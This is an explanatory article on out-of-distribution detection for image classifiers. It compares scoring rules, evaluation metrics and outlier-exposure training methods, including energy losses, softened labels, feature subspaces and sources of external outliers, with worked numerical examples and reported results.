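# Outlier exposure for out-of-distribution detection: synthetic versus external outlier data

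## What out-of-distribution detection is and how it is measured

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising when an input belongs to none of the classes a machine-learning classifier was trained on. Such an input is called out-of-distribution (OOD), and the classifier should flag it, for instance by handing it to a person. An in-distribution (ID) input comes from the same distribution as the training data and belongs to one of the training classes. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give the example of a food classifier that receives a selfie, which it should reject rather than label as a dish. A confident wrong guess is more dangerous in a self-driving car, where the unfamiliar thing may be an object on the road.

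One way to improve a classifier's out-of-distribution detection is to train it on examples that fit none of its classes. Researchers call these examples outliers and the practice outlier exposure. The outliers can be real photographs from another dataset (external outliers) or synthetic examples (virtual outliers), and researchers disagree about which work better.

Mainstream OOD detection aims to detect semantic shift, in which an image belongs to a new class, rather than covariate shift, in which an image's appearance changes but its class does not. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) point out in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a widely used benchmark, that a blurry photograph of a dog, for example, still shows a dog, and a dog classifier should recognise it as one.

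### Why a classifier answers when no class fits

An image classifier works in two stages. A feature extractor turns the image into a feature vector, a list of a few hundred or a few thousand numbers. A final layer then turns the feature vector into one number per class, called a logit. A larger logit means stronger evidence for that class. The softmax function converts the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ of $K$ classes into probabilities:

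$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

These probabilities always add up to 1 across the training classes, which leaves no probability for "none of these". A network with the classes "waterbird" and "landbird" has to divide 100% between them even when the picture shows a toaster.

The network could indicate uncertainty by dividing the probability evenly among the classes, but it often does not. Part of the reason is the exponential in the formula. With two classes, a gap of 5 between the logits gives the class with the larger logit a probability of 99.3%. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%.

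Training rewards a network only for telling its classes apart, so a network that separates cats from dogs may confidently call an airplane a cat if the airplane has the features that separate the two. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The dogs' feature vectors overlapped heavily with those of the cats because nothing in the training had required features that distinguish the two animals. A detector that measured distance from the training data in feature space did barely better than guessing.

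*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a classifier's confidence does not have to fade as inputs get further from the training data. The theorem covers networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. When an input is multiplied by a larger and larger factor, it stays in one region beyond some point. The logits there change at fixed rates, and as long as no two classes share exactly the same rates, for almost every starting input one logit grows beyond the others without limit and its softmax probability approaches 1. Pixel values are bounded, so the theorem does not apply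 directly to photographs.

### Two scoring rules

High confidence on OOD inputs would not matter much if confidence on ID inputs were reliably higher still. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that it usually is higher, though the gap can be small. This makes a simple detector possible: reduce the network's output to one number, accept the input if the number is above a threshold, and flag it otherwise. The function that produces the number is the scoring rule. Hendrycks and Gimpel used the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which is just the probability of the predicted class:

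$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_k \, p_k(x)$$

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a rule that works on the logits directly. They define the energy of an input as

$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k / T}$$

where $T$ is a constant called the temperature, here set to 1. The score is the negative energy, $S_{\text{energy}}(x) = -E(x)$, so that a high score again means "probably ID".

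The MSP depends only on the differences between logits, while the energy score also depends on how large they are. Suppose the bird classifier gives one image the logits 9 and 4, and another image the logits 6 and 1. The gap is 5 in both cases, so the MSP is 99.3% for both, but the energy scores are about 9.0 and 6.0. Since $\log S_{\text{MSP}} = z_{\max} - S_{\text{energy}}$, the MSP reflects the energy score only after the largest logit has been subtracted, which removes much of the useful signal. Liu and colleagues give a real example from a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as airplanes and birds. A CIFAR-10 image and a photograph of a house number got MSPs of 1.0 and 0.99, but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11.

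Liu and colleagues argue that ordinary training lowers the energy of ID images. The argument is somewhat loose, because adding the same constant to every logit does not change the usual training loss, so the loss alone cannot determine their overall level. The tendency of ID images to get larger logits is better read as an empirical pattern with exceptions.

### FPR95 and AUROC

The threshold is usually set so that the detector accepts 95% of ID images, because ID images are always available and nobody knows in advance which OOD inputs will appear. FPR95 (the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate) is the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts at that threshold, so lower is better.

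Suppose a detector scores 100 ID images and 100 OOD images. The threshold goes just below the 95th-highest ID score, so 95 ID images pass and 5 raise a false alarm. If 33 OOD images also score above the threshold, FPR95 is 33%, and the detector has caught the other 67. A detector that assigned scores at random would have an FPR95 of about 95%.

The other common measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input. It does not depend on a single threshold. The 200 images above form 100 × 100 = 10,000 pairs of one ID and one OOD image. If the ID image has the higher score in 9,200 of them, AUROC is 92%. An AUROC of 50% is chance level, and 100% is perfect separation.

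Neither number depends on how common OOD inputs are, which makes methods easier to compare but can mislead anyone planning to use one. Suppose the detector from the example processes 10,000 images, of which only 100 are OOD. It flags 67 of those and 5% of the 9,900 ID images, or 495, so roughly seven out of eight alarms are false. In *Beyond AUROC & Co. for Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance*, Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also criticize the standard metrics for giving little weight to the choice of threshold.

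Papers also disagree about which inputs count as "positive". Liu and colleagues count ID inputs as positive, which gives the definition of FPR95 above. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) count OOD inputs as positive in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, the paper that named outlier exposure. Their threshold catches 95% of the OOD inputs, and their false positives are ID inputs flagged as OOD. In the example, they would raise the threshold until only 5 OOD images remained above it, then count the ID images below it, which need not number 33. AUROC is the same under both conventions, as Hendrycks and Gimpel note.

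The *OpenOOD* benchmark (2022) treats ID inputs as positive, but its successor, version 1.5, treats OOD inputs as positive. *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* (Regmi, 2026), whose argument about outliers is discussed later, mixes the two conventions. Its description of the threshold fits the first, but its description of the metric, in which a lower rate means fewer ID samples mistaken for OOD, fits the second. FPR95 values can be compared safely within a paper that scores all methods the same way, but comparing them across papers needs more care.

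### Scoring a finished network and changing its training

MSP and the energy score are post-hoc methods, which use a trained network without changing its weights. Yang and colleagues note that this matters in production, where retraining can be prohibitively expensive. Other methods change the training so that the network's outputs for in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs are easier to tell apart. Outlier exposure does this by adding a loss term that trains the network to assign equal probability to every class when given an outlier. The two approaches can be combined, since a retrained network still needs a scoring rule.

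Liu and colleagues tested both on the same CIFAR-10 network. For the retrained versions, they trained the network for ten more epochs (passes through the data) with outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large collection scraped from the web. The figures are averages over six OOD test sets.

| Network | Method | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished | MSP | 51.04% | 90.90% |
| Finished | Energy score | 33.01% | 91.88% |
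| Retrained with outliers | Outlier exposure | 8.53% | 98.30% |
| Retrained with outliers | Energy-based training | 3.32% | 98.92% |

A better scoring rule lowered FPR95 by 18 points, and adding outliers removed most of what remained. The table also shows why papers report both metrics. AUROC changes by only one point between the first two rows, and on two of the six test sets, textures and house numbers, the energy score improved FPR95 but slightly worsened AUROC.

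However, these test sets make detection easier because they consist of textures, house numbers and scenes, which look little like the ten CIFAR-10 classes. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs with 1,000 classes, Li and colleagues tested 14 already trained models with MSP, energy and similar scores and found an average FPR95 above 60%. The difficulty of detection depends a good deal on how similar the OOD inputs are to the training images.

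### Conventional, spurious and fine-grained OOD

Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*, make this more exact by splitting an image into two components. The invariant features determine its class: for a bird, the shape of the beak and claws or the colour of the plumage. The environmental features do not determine it, and the background is the standard example. An image is then a function of both,

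$$x = \tau(z_{\text{inv}}, z_{\text{env}})$$

where $\tau$ stands for whatever process turns the two into pixels.

An environmental feature becomes spurious when it is correlated with the label in the training set. Waterbirds, a benchmark built to study this, pastes most of its waterbirds onto water and most of its landbirds onto land. A network can classify most of these images correctly using only the background. It will then have high accuracy on similar test images, and the training loss will not show that it has learned to recognize backgrounds rather than birds.

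The split separates different kinds of OOD input, which the same waterbird-or-landbird classifier can illustrate. A cat in a living room is conventional OOD, since both the object and the environment differ from anything in the training data. A boat on a lake is spurious OOD, because the image contains no bird but does contain water, which the training data associates with the label "waterbird". A network that relies on the water is likely to give that label with high confidence. Benchmarks usually leave out the boat too, so their test images show only water or land.

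In a fine-grained OOD input, the invariant features, which belong to the object rather than the background, closely resemble those of a training class, but the object belongs to no training class. Regmi's example is a hen, though a hen is arguably a landbird. The experiments use clearer cases. For aircraft, Regmi trains a network on 90 categories and holds out 10 others to test whether the detector can distinguish unfamiliar aircraft from familiar ones. By Regmi's definition, an input with a familiar background and a nearly familiar object is both spurious and fine-grained.

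Many benchmarks divide OOD data more coarsely, into near-OOD and far-OOD. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues count other collections of everyday objects as near, and digits, textures and scenery as far. They found ImageNet's classes too varied to sort by meaning, so they grouped the test sets by how poorly existing detectors performed on them. Neither division indicates whether an OOD image shares a spurious feature with the training set.

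That omission matters for outlier exposure because a network trained to give uncertain predictions on outliers can do so using any feature that separates them from the training images. If the bird classifier's outliers are all indoor photographs, the absence of water and forest is enough to identify them, and the network can still classify an empty lake as a waterbird. Outliers that show water without birds would remove that shortcut, though they might not help much with the hen. The results of outlier exposure therefore depend on where the training outliers come from and what they contain.

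## How a classifier is trained to be unsure about outliers

At each training step in outlier exposure, the network receives a batch of labelled ID images and a batch of outliers, which need no labels. On the ID images the loss is the usual cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. On the outliers a uniform distribution takes the place of the label, so the target for each of the $K$ classes is a probability of $1/K$. The full objective in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* is

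$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x')\Big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $\lambda$ sets how much the outliers count. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich use $\lambda = 0.5$ for images and 1.0 for text, values they chose so that the effect on classification accuracy would be negligible. In most of their experiments, which the next section covers, they start from a finished network and fine-tune it for a few epochs, though they note that training from scratch with outliers can work even better. They also consider replacing the uniform target with the class frequencies when some classes are much more common than others, but the uniform target worked well enough on their data.

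### The gradient on an outlier

Since $\log p_k = z_k - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$, the loss on a single outlier simplifies to

$$L_{\text{OE}} = \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} z_k$$

The derivative of the first term with respect to the logit $z_k$ is the softmax probability $p_k$, and the derivative of the second is $1/K$. The gradient is therefore

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{OE}}}{\partial z_k} = p_k - \frac{1}{K}$$

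Training moves each logit against its gradient, so classes with more than an even share of the probability lose some of it and the others gain.

Suppose a network with three classes gives an outlier the logits (2.89, 0, 0), which correspond to probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. The loss is $-(\ln 0.90 + 2\ln 0.05)/3 \approx 2.03$. Its minimum is $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$, when all three probabilities are 1/3. The gradient with respect to the logits is (0.57, −0.28, −0.28), so a gradient descent step of size 1 changes them to (2.32, 0.28, 0.28). The probabilities become about 0.79, 0.10 and 0.10, and the loss falls to 1.59. Further steps bring the three logits closer together.

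Training changes an image's logits only by changing the network's weights, which all images share. Training on some outliers can therefore lower the network's confidence on outliers that were not in the training data. It can also affect how the network classifies in-distribution images.

### Setting margins on the energy

The three components of the gradient add up to zero, as they do for any number of classes. A gradient step on the logits therefore doesn't change their average, though it makes them more equal. With ten classes, an outlier whose logits are all 0 and an outlier whose logits are all 10 both have the minimum loss, but their energies are −2.3 and −12.3, so a detector that uses the energy score would treat them very differently.

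Liu and colleagues therefore train on the energy itself. They keep the cross-entropy on ID images and replace the uniform-target term with

$$L_{\text{energy}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{in}}}\big[\max(0,\, E(x) - m_{\text{in}})^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}}\big[\max(0,\, m_{\text{out}} - E(x'))^2\big]$$

and give it a weight of 0.1. For CIFAR-10 the best margins were $m_{\text{in}} = -23$ and $m_{\text{out}} = -5$. An ID image adds to the loss only if its energy is above −23, and an outlier only if its energy is below −5. The CIFAR-10 image in the previous section had an energy of −11.19 before this training, so its penalty would be $11.81^2 \approx 139$. The house number, at −7.11, would have a penalty of only $2.11^2 \approx 4.5$ if it were one of the outliers. In this example, most of the pressure is on the ID image to have larger logits.

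Liu and colleagues also tried a single margin on the difference between the two energies. The difference became stable but the energies themselves did not, and training went more smoothly with two separate margins.

The energy loss allows the network to favor one class on an outlier. For example, an outlier with one logit of 4 and nine logits of 0 has an energy of −4.15, so it adds nothing to the loss, although the network gives one class a probability of 86%. Being "unsure" here means having little total evidence across all the classes, and the energy score is the natural way to measure that at test time.

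Which of the two losses detects better seems to depend on the setup. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, Liu and colleagues got an FPR95 of 47.55% with the energy loss and 58.10% with the uniform target. Choi, Jeong and Choi (2023), in *Balanced Energy Regularization Loss for Out-of-distribution Detection*, found a similar advantage for the energy loss with a different network, 43.02% against 51.72%. But in *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Shen, Fang and colleagues (2026) found that the energy loss did worse, with 18.15% against 13.76% on CIFAR-10 and 66.94% against 61.94% on ImageNet. The first two groups took their outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, whereas Shen and colleagues used other collections. That could explain the reversal, especially if the margins need retuning for each set of outliers, but the test sets also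 differed.

### Balancing the outliers

A classifier does not assign outliers evenly across classes. For example, a street-scene network that labels pasted-in objects pixel by pixel assigns far more of those pixels to some classes, such as road, than to others. Choi and colleagues argue that the loss should give more weight to outliers assigned to the classes that receive the most.

They first run a finished network on the outliers and count how many it assigns to each class, which gives a share $P_j$ for class $j$. For each outlier they then compute

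$$Z(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{K} p_j(x)\, P_j$$

which is large when the network puts the outlier in a crowded class. An exponent on the shares controls how strongly the crowding counts. $Z$ enters the energy loss twice, by raising the margin for the outlier and by multiplying its penalty:

$$Z(x)\,\max\big(0,\; m_{\text{out}} + \alpha Z(x) - E(x)\big)^2$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant. (Choi and colleagues print the difference inside the brackets with the opposite sign, which would penalize outliers for having high energy, the reverse of the aim.)

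The correction helps most when the training classes are uneven in size. On a version of CIFAR-10 whose largest class has 100 times as many images as its smallest, it lowered FPR95 from 33.79% to 30.60% and raised accuracy from 74.53% to 76.22%. Every strength of correction that Choi and colleagues tried gave a lower FPR95 than the plain energy loss. Reversing the correction, so that outliers in the emptier classes counted more, raised FPR95 to 39.82% and cut accuracy to 64.24%. This is good evidence that the crowding matters and that the gain does not come merely from having more constants to adjust. On ordinary CIFAR-10, the correction lowered FPR95 by only 0.3 points and lowered accuracy by the same amount.

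### A separate class for outliers

A more direct approach is to give the network an extra output, class $K+1$, and label every outlier with it. The network then has an output for "none of these", which the uniform target doesn't provide.

To see what difference this makes, imagine a network flexible enough to reach the lowest possible loss. At an input $x$ that could be either an ID image or an outlier, cross-entropy is lowest when the prediction equals the weighted average of the two targets. Write $r(x)$ for the probability that $x$ is ID, with outliers weighted by $\lambda$, and $P(k \mid x)$ for the probability of class $k$ if it is. Training with the uniform target then leads to

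$$p_k(x) = r(x)\,P(k \mid x) + \frac{1 - r(x)}{K}$$

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) thus mixes doubt about which class an input belongs to with doubt about whether it is ID at all. Suppose a three-class network sees a blurred photograph that is certainly ID but equally likely to be a cat or a dog. Its MSP is 50%. Another input has only a 25% chance of being ID, but if it is ID, it is certainly a truck. Its MSP is $0.25 + 0.75/3$, also 50%. If the network had an extra class for outliers, that class would have a probability of 0% for the photograph and 75% for the other input, so a detector could tell them apart.

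The advantage depends on which output the detector uses. The largest probability among the $K$ ordinary classes is $r(x)$ multiplied by the largest $P(k \mid x)$, which again mixes the two quantities. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) reports that outlier exposure and training with a background class both in effect combine these quantities. It also finds that a simple binary discriminator between ID images and outliers is a strong detector if it is trained together with the classifier. The mixing gives some support to an objection by Li and colleagues, who argue that outlier exposure still leaves the network with only ID classes to choose from, and that uncertainty about the class is the wrong quantity for detecting OOD inputs. The formula suggests that the uniform target reduces this problem but does not remove it.

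Li and colleagues do not think an extra class solves the problem either. They trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with images of cups and skyscrapers as the outlier class. It then recognized bottles and cans as outliers but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. They conclude that the extra class works only when the training outliers resemble later OOD inputs. But they used only two kinds of outlier, so the result may be due more to the narrow outlier data than to the extra class.

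Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AOE*, compared the extra class with the uniform target using much more varied outliers, and neither was clearly better. For the CIFAR networks, the outliers came from TIN-597, a set of 597 ImageNet classes that don't overlap with CIFAR or the test sets. On CIFAR-10, the extra class did worse by 2.8 points of FPR95 on near-OOD images and 1.3 on far-OOD images. On CIFAR-100 and a 200-class subset of ImageNet, it did better by 0.2 to 3.7 points.

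### Softer labels for outliers

Wan and colleagues' main proposal is to change the labels, because they argue that the uniform target suppresses too much. Suppose a network knows cats, dogs and trucks, and one of the outliers is a school bus. The bus resembles a truck more than a cat, but the uniform target trains the network to ignore the resemblance. Wan and colleagues call this over-softening and claim that it makes ID and OOD inputs harder to separate.

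Their method, Adaptive Confidence Outlier Exposure (AOE), uses a flattened copy of the network's own prediction as the label. It divides the logits by a temperature $T$ above 1 before applying the softmax:

$$q_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j/T}}$$

With the label held fixed, the gradient for logit $k$ is $p_k - q_k$ instead of $p_k - 1/K$. In the example with probabilities 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, a temperature of $T = 2$ gives the label (0.68, 0.16, 0.16) and the gradient (0.22, −0.11, −0.11). This gradient has the same direction as the one from the uniform label but is less than half as large. The network learns $T$ during training, with one term that favours flat labels and another that keeps the labels close to the predictions. In the reported runs, $T$ settled between 1.5 and 2 and then drifted down. The detector does not use $T$ at test time.

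Wan and colleagues support the argument with two theorems. The first gives an upper limit on separation, which they define as the average confidence on ID inputs minus the average confidence on OOD inputs. The limit depends on the gap between the two largest logits. They interpret it as a trade-off in which narrowing the gap on outliers helps up to a point and then hurts.

The formula does not support that interpretation. The proof assumes that under uniform targets the average gap on outliers is below $\ln(K-1)$, or about 2.2 for ten classes. In that range, narrowing the gap raises the upper limit, apart from a remainder term that the theorem leaves unspecified. An upper limit also cannot show that separation gets worse. By this definition, if confidence on ID inputs stays the same, separation is greatest when every OOD prediction is uniform. Any harm would have to come from side effects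 on ID inputs, or on OOD inputs unlike the training outliers, and the theorem does not describe these effects.

The second theorem gives the size of one training step with a softened label. Wan and colleagues deduce from it that this step narrows the gap by less than a step with a uniform label would. The three-class example is consistent with this, but a smaller step is not necessarily better. The softened label also changes during training, because it is a flattened copy of the current prediction. Only a uniform prediction is identical to its flattened copy, so as long as $T$ stays above 1, softened labels still move predictions towards uniformity, but more slowly.

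The case for AOE therefore depends on its test results. Wan and colleagues tested it on ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network. The table shows results for the version that learns the temperature and the weights together.

| Training set | Treatment of outliers | Near-OOD FPR95 | Far-OOD FPR95 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | No outliers (MSP) | 48.17% | 31.72% | 95.06% |
| CIFAR-10 | Uniform target | 19.84% | 13.13% | 94.63% |
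| CIFAR-10 | Extra class | 22.64% | 14.44% | 93.83% |
| CIFAR-10 | Softened target (AOE) | 17.44% | 10.62% | 94.79% |
| CIFAR-100 | No outliers (MSP) | 54.80% | 58.70% | 77.25% |
| CIFAR-100 | Uniform target | 30.73% | 54.82% | 76.84% |
| CIFAR-100 | Extra class | 30.49% | 51.10% | 75.96% |
| CIFAR-100 | Softened target (AOE) | 30.09% | 46.12% | 76.90% |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | No outliers (MSP) | 54.82% | 35.43% | 86.37% |
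| ImageNet, 200 classes | Uniform target | 52.55% | 35.18% | 85.78% |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | Extra class | 51.64% | 34.30% | 86.27% |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | Softened target (AOE) | 50.83% | 33.08% | 86.49% |

AOE has a lower FPR95 than the uniform target in all six comparisons, usually by about two points. The figures in the abstract are slightly higher in two cases because they come from whichever of two versions of AOE did better. On ImageNet, the uniform target's gain over using no outliers is also about two points.

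The largest gain, 8.7 points on far-OOD images for CIFAR-100, is the hardest to credit to preserved resemblances. When Wan and colleagues replaced the softened labels with random soft labels, which carry no information about what an outlier looks like, FPR95 still fell from 54.82% to 50.19%, about half of the gain, although results varied by several points between runs. With a WideResNet, a network with wider layers, the uniform target already reached 36.30% on the same test, and AOE improved on it by only 1.3 points. Softer labels seem to help a little, but it is less clear that they help for the reason Wan and colleagues give.

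### Moving the loss to the features

All of these losses act on the logits. Shen and colleagues apply theirs to the feature vector, one stage earlier, in a method called RecOE. It learns two subspaces, each defined by a small set of directions in feature space. One is meant to capture how ID features vary and the other how outlier features vary. If the columns of a matrix $U$ are the directions, the reconstruction error of a feature vector $h$ is

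$$e(h; U) = \lVert h - UU^\top h \rVert^2$$

or the squared length of the part of $h$ that lies outside the subspace. Before computing it, RecOE scales each feature vector to length 1 and subtracts an average. The training loss lowers each group's error in its own subspace, penalizes errors below a margin in the other group's subspace, and discourages the two subspaces from sharing directions. The detection score is the error in the outlier subspace minus the error in the ID subspace, so a high score indicates an ID image.

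RecOE lowered FPR95 from the uniform target's 13.76% to 4.36% on CIFAR-10, and from 61.94% to 36.32% on ImageNet. Its accuracy was within about 0.2 points of the uniform target's in both cases. These gains are much larger than AOE's, but the new loss accounts for only part of them. When Shen and colleagues froze the ImageNet network and trained only the subspaces, FPR95 was 46.78%. Mahalanobis++, a post-hoc method based on distances between features, reached 49.54% without any outliers. Much of the advantage on ImageNet therefore comes from scoring features rather than logits. The outliers mattered more on CIFAR-10, where Mahalanobis++ did worse than the uniform target, at 19.56%.

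RecOE had a mixed result when the outliers came from the same source as the training images. Shen and colleagues used 100 ImageNet classes as ID data and 800 others as outliers. FPR95 improved from 69.17% to 63.57%, but AUROC fell from 85.78% to 80.78%. Outliers synthesized from the training images have even more in common with those images, so RecOE's lead over the uniform target may not carry over to synthetic outliers. ASCOOD, Regmi's method for such outliers, also modifies the features, by standardizing them, as a later section explains.

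### What outlier exposure costs

In the table above, the uniform target lowered accuracy on ID images by between 0.4 and 0.6 points compared with ordinary training. Liu and colleagues found similarly small changes. On CIFAR-10, the test error was 5.16% for the original network, 5.32% after training with the uniform target and 4.87% after training with the energy loss. On CIFAR-100, the corresponding errors were 24.04%, 24.30% and 24.58%. They fine-tuned each network only once, so differences this small could be due to chance.

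In Shen and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, accuracy rose from 68.72% to 75.90% after fine-tuning with the uniform target. The whole increase may be due to the extra training on ID images that the network also received during fine-tuning.

Outlier exposure has a more serious drawback under covariate shift, when the classes stay the same but the images look different. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without TIN-597 outliers, using the uniform target and a weight of 0.5. They then measured accuracy on three shifted datasets. STL-10 and CINIC-10 contain the same kinds of object from other sources, and CIFAR-10-C contains CIFAR-10 images with 15 types of corruption, such as blur, noise and fog. Averaged over three training runs, outlier exposure reduced accuracy by over 10% across these datasets. It improved detection on most of the OOD test sets, but not on handwritten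 digits.

Li and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to training the network to be uncertain over a large and varied set of inputs. Accuracy depends only on which class gets the highest probability, so lower confidence alone would not reduce it. A network that gives "truck" 20% and every other class less than 10% still classifies a truck correctly. But when the logits are nearly equal, a small error is enough to put the wrong class first. A truck in fog or unusual light may be similar enough to the outliers for this to happen.

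The source of the outliers may make it worse. TIN-597 consists of ImageNet pictures, and so do STL-10 and much of CINIC-10. If a network has learned to be unsure about anything resembling a shrunken ImageNet photograph, it would also be unsure about many of these test images, even when they show a familiar object. This cannot be the whole explanation, because CIFAR-10-C contains no ImageNet pictures.

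Tests on ordinary ID images can miss most of this damage. Li and colleagues report that accuracy also fell on those images, but Wan and colleagues, using the same architecture, training set and outliers, measured a drop of only 0.4 points. For a detector in a car or a hospital, where lighting and equipment change more often than new kinds of object appear, the loss under covariate shift could outweigh the gain in detection. Li and colleagues tested only one network and one set of outliers, so the loss may well differ with others.

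## Which external images make good outliers

In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich took their outliers from very large collections of real images. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or SVHN (photographs of house numbers), the outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images. For networks trained on Tiny ImageNet (200 ImageNet classes at low resolution) or Places365 (photographs of 365 kinds of scene), they came from ImageNet-22K, which has about 22,000 classes. To keep the outliers separate from the test data, the researchers removed all CIFAR images from Tiny Images and all images of the standard 1,000-class ImageNet from ImageNet-22K. The OOD test sets included random noise, icons, textures and scenes.

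The table shows averages over ten runs. FPR95 here follows the reversed convention, which counts false alarms on ID images.

| Training set | FPR95, MSP | FPR95, OE | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, OE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 6.3% | 0.1% | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.9% | 9.5% | 89.3% | 97.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.7% | 38.5% | 73.1% | 87.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 66.3% | 14.0% | 64.9% | 92.2% |
| Places365 | 63.5% | 28.2% | 66.5% | 90.6% |

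The method also worked on text, with Wikipedia sentences as outliers. For a network that sorts questions by type, it cut the false alarm rate from 43.5% to 0.8%, measured at the threshold that catches 90% of OOD inputs.

The outliers did not have to resemble the test images, but they did have to be varied. Training the house-number network with ordinary photographs as outliers made it better at flagging emojis. A CIFAR-100 network, however, gained almost nothing from CIFAR-10 outliers. For a CIFAR-10 network, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich varied the number of CIFAR-100 classes among the outliers and measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a detector catches more OOD images with fewer false alarms. The area was 78.5% with 10 classes, 85.1% with 30 and 85.3% with 50, and further classes barely helped. The number of images mattered much less, since 50,000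 images from Tiny Images worked almost as well as the full collection.

### Noise and GAN images as outliers

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich also tried making outliers by adding noise to images. The network quickly memorized the statistical pattern of the noise, a shortcut that was enough to identify these outliers but did not make it better at detecting other OOD images.

They had somewhat more success with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network generates images and another tries to tell them from real ones. An earlier method by Kimin Lee and colleagues trains a GAN alongside the classifier to produce images close to the training data, and trains the classifier to be unsure about them. On CIFAR-10, the GAN worsened FPR95 from 32.3% to 37.3% but improved AUROC from 88.1% to 89.6%. When Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich then fine-tuned the GAN-trained network on real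 outliers, FPR95 fell to 11.8% and AUROC rose to 97.2%. On CIFAR-100, FPR95 was 66.6% for an ordinary network, 66.2% with the GAN and 49.0% after fine-tuning on real outliers.

This is good evidence that varied real images work better than the GAN images of 2018, but weak evidence against synthetic outliers in general. GANs at the time could not reliably generate even Tiny ImageNet pictures. Lee and colleagues had also tuned their method separately for each OOD test set, whereas Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich used the default settings throughout. Keeping the settings fixed is a fairer test of detecting unknown inputs, but other settings might have suited the GAN better.

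Real images that lack variety may work no better than noise as outliers. *Towards Trustworthy Dataset Distillation* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) compared outlier sources for networks trained on a very small synthetic summary of a dataset, with ten images per class. AUROC was 63.36% without outliers, 66.33% with images of house numbers, 66.81% with Gaussian noise and 70.12% with 300,000 random web images. These differences may not carry over to networks trained on full datasets, but they agree with the 2018 finding that variety matters.

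### What replaced 80 Million Tiny Images

The full Tiny Images collection is no longer available because it contained offensive material. *DOS* (Jiang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) used two replacements in its CIFAR experiments, TI-300K, which is a random subset of 300,000 Tiny Images, and ImageNet-RC, which is a low-resolution version of ImageNet. *OpenOOD v1.5* uses TIN-597 as outliers for the CIFAR datasets. For its 200-class subset of ImageNet, it uses the other 800 classes.

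The choice of outlier images can matter more than the choice of method. When Jiang and colleagues trained a CIFAR-100 network with the uniform target, its average FPR95 was 47.1% with TI-300K and 10.0% with ImageNet-RC. Part of the gap may be an artifact, because shrinking may have left similar traces in the ImageNet-RC images and in two test sets of shrunken scene photographs, where FPR95 fell to 0.0%. But FPR95 also fell from 54.7% to 30.9% on Places365 and from 57.0% to 8.8% on textures.

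### Mining the hardest outliers

Many outliers in a large pool have little effect on training because the network already distinguishes them from ID images. *ATOM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) proposed outlier mining, which looks for the outliers that the current network is most likely to mistake for ID images.

Their network has an extra class for outliers. Before each epoch, the method draws 400,000 images at random from the pool and sorts them by the probability that the current network assigns to the extra class, from lowest to highest. The images at the top of the list are the hardest, since the network is most likely to mistake them for in-distribution images. The method skips a fraction $q$ of the list from the top and trains on the next 100,000 images for one epoch. With $q = 0.125$, for example, it skips 50,000 images and uses those ranked 50,001 to 150,000.

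Chen and colleagues call their method NTOM without adversarial training and ATOM with it. Adversarial training slightly changes the pixels of half the outliers to make them as hard as possible to detect. With adversarial training in both cases, replacing random outliers with mined ones lowered FPR95 from 2.65% to 1.69% on CIFAR-10 and from 51.50% to 32.30% on CIFAR-100.

Mining alone did not protect against deliberate attacks. When Chen and colleagues made small adversarial changes to the OOD test images, FPR95 on CIFAR-10 rose to 99.94% for OE and 99.90% for NTOM, but only to 20.55% for ATOM.

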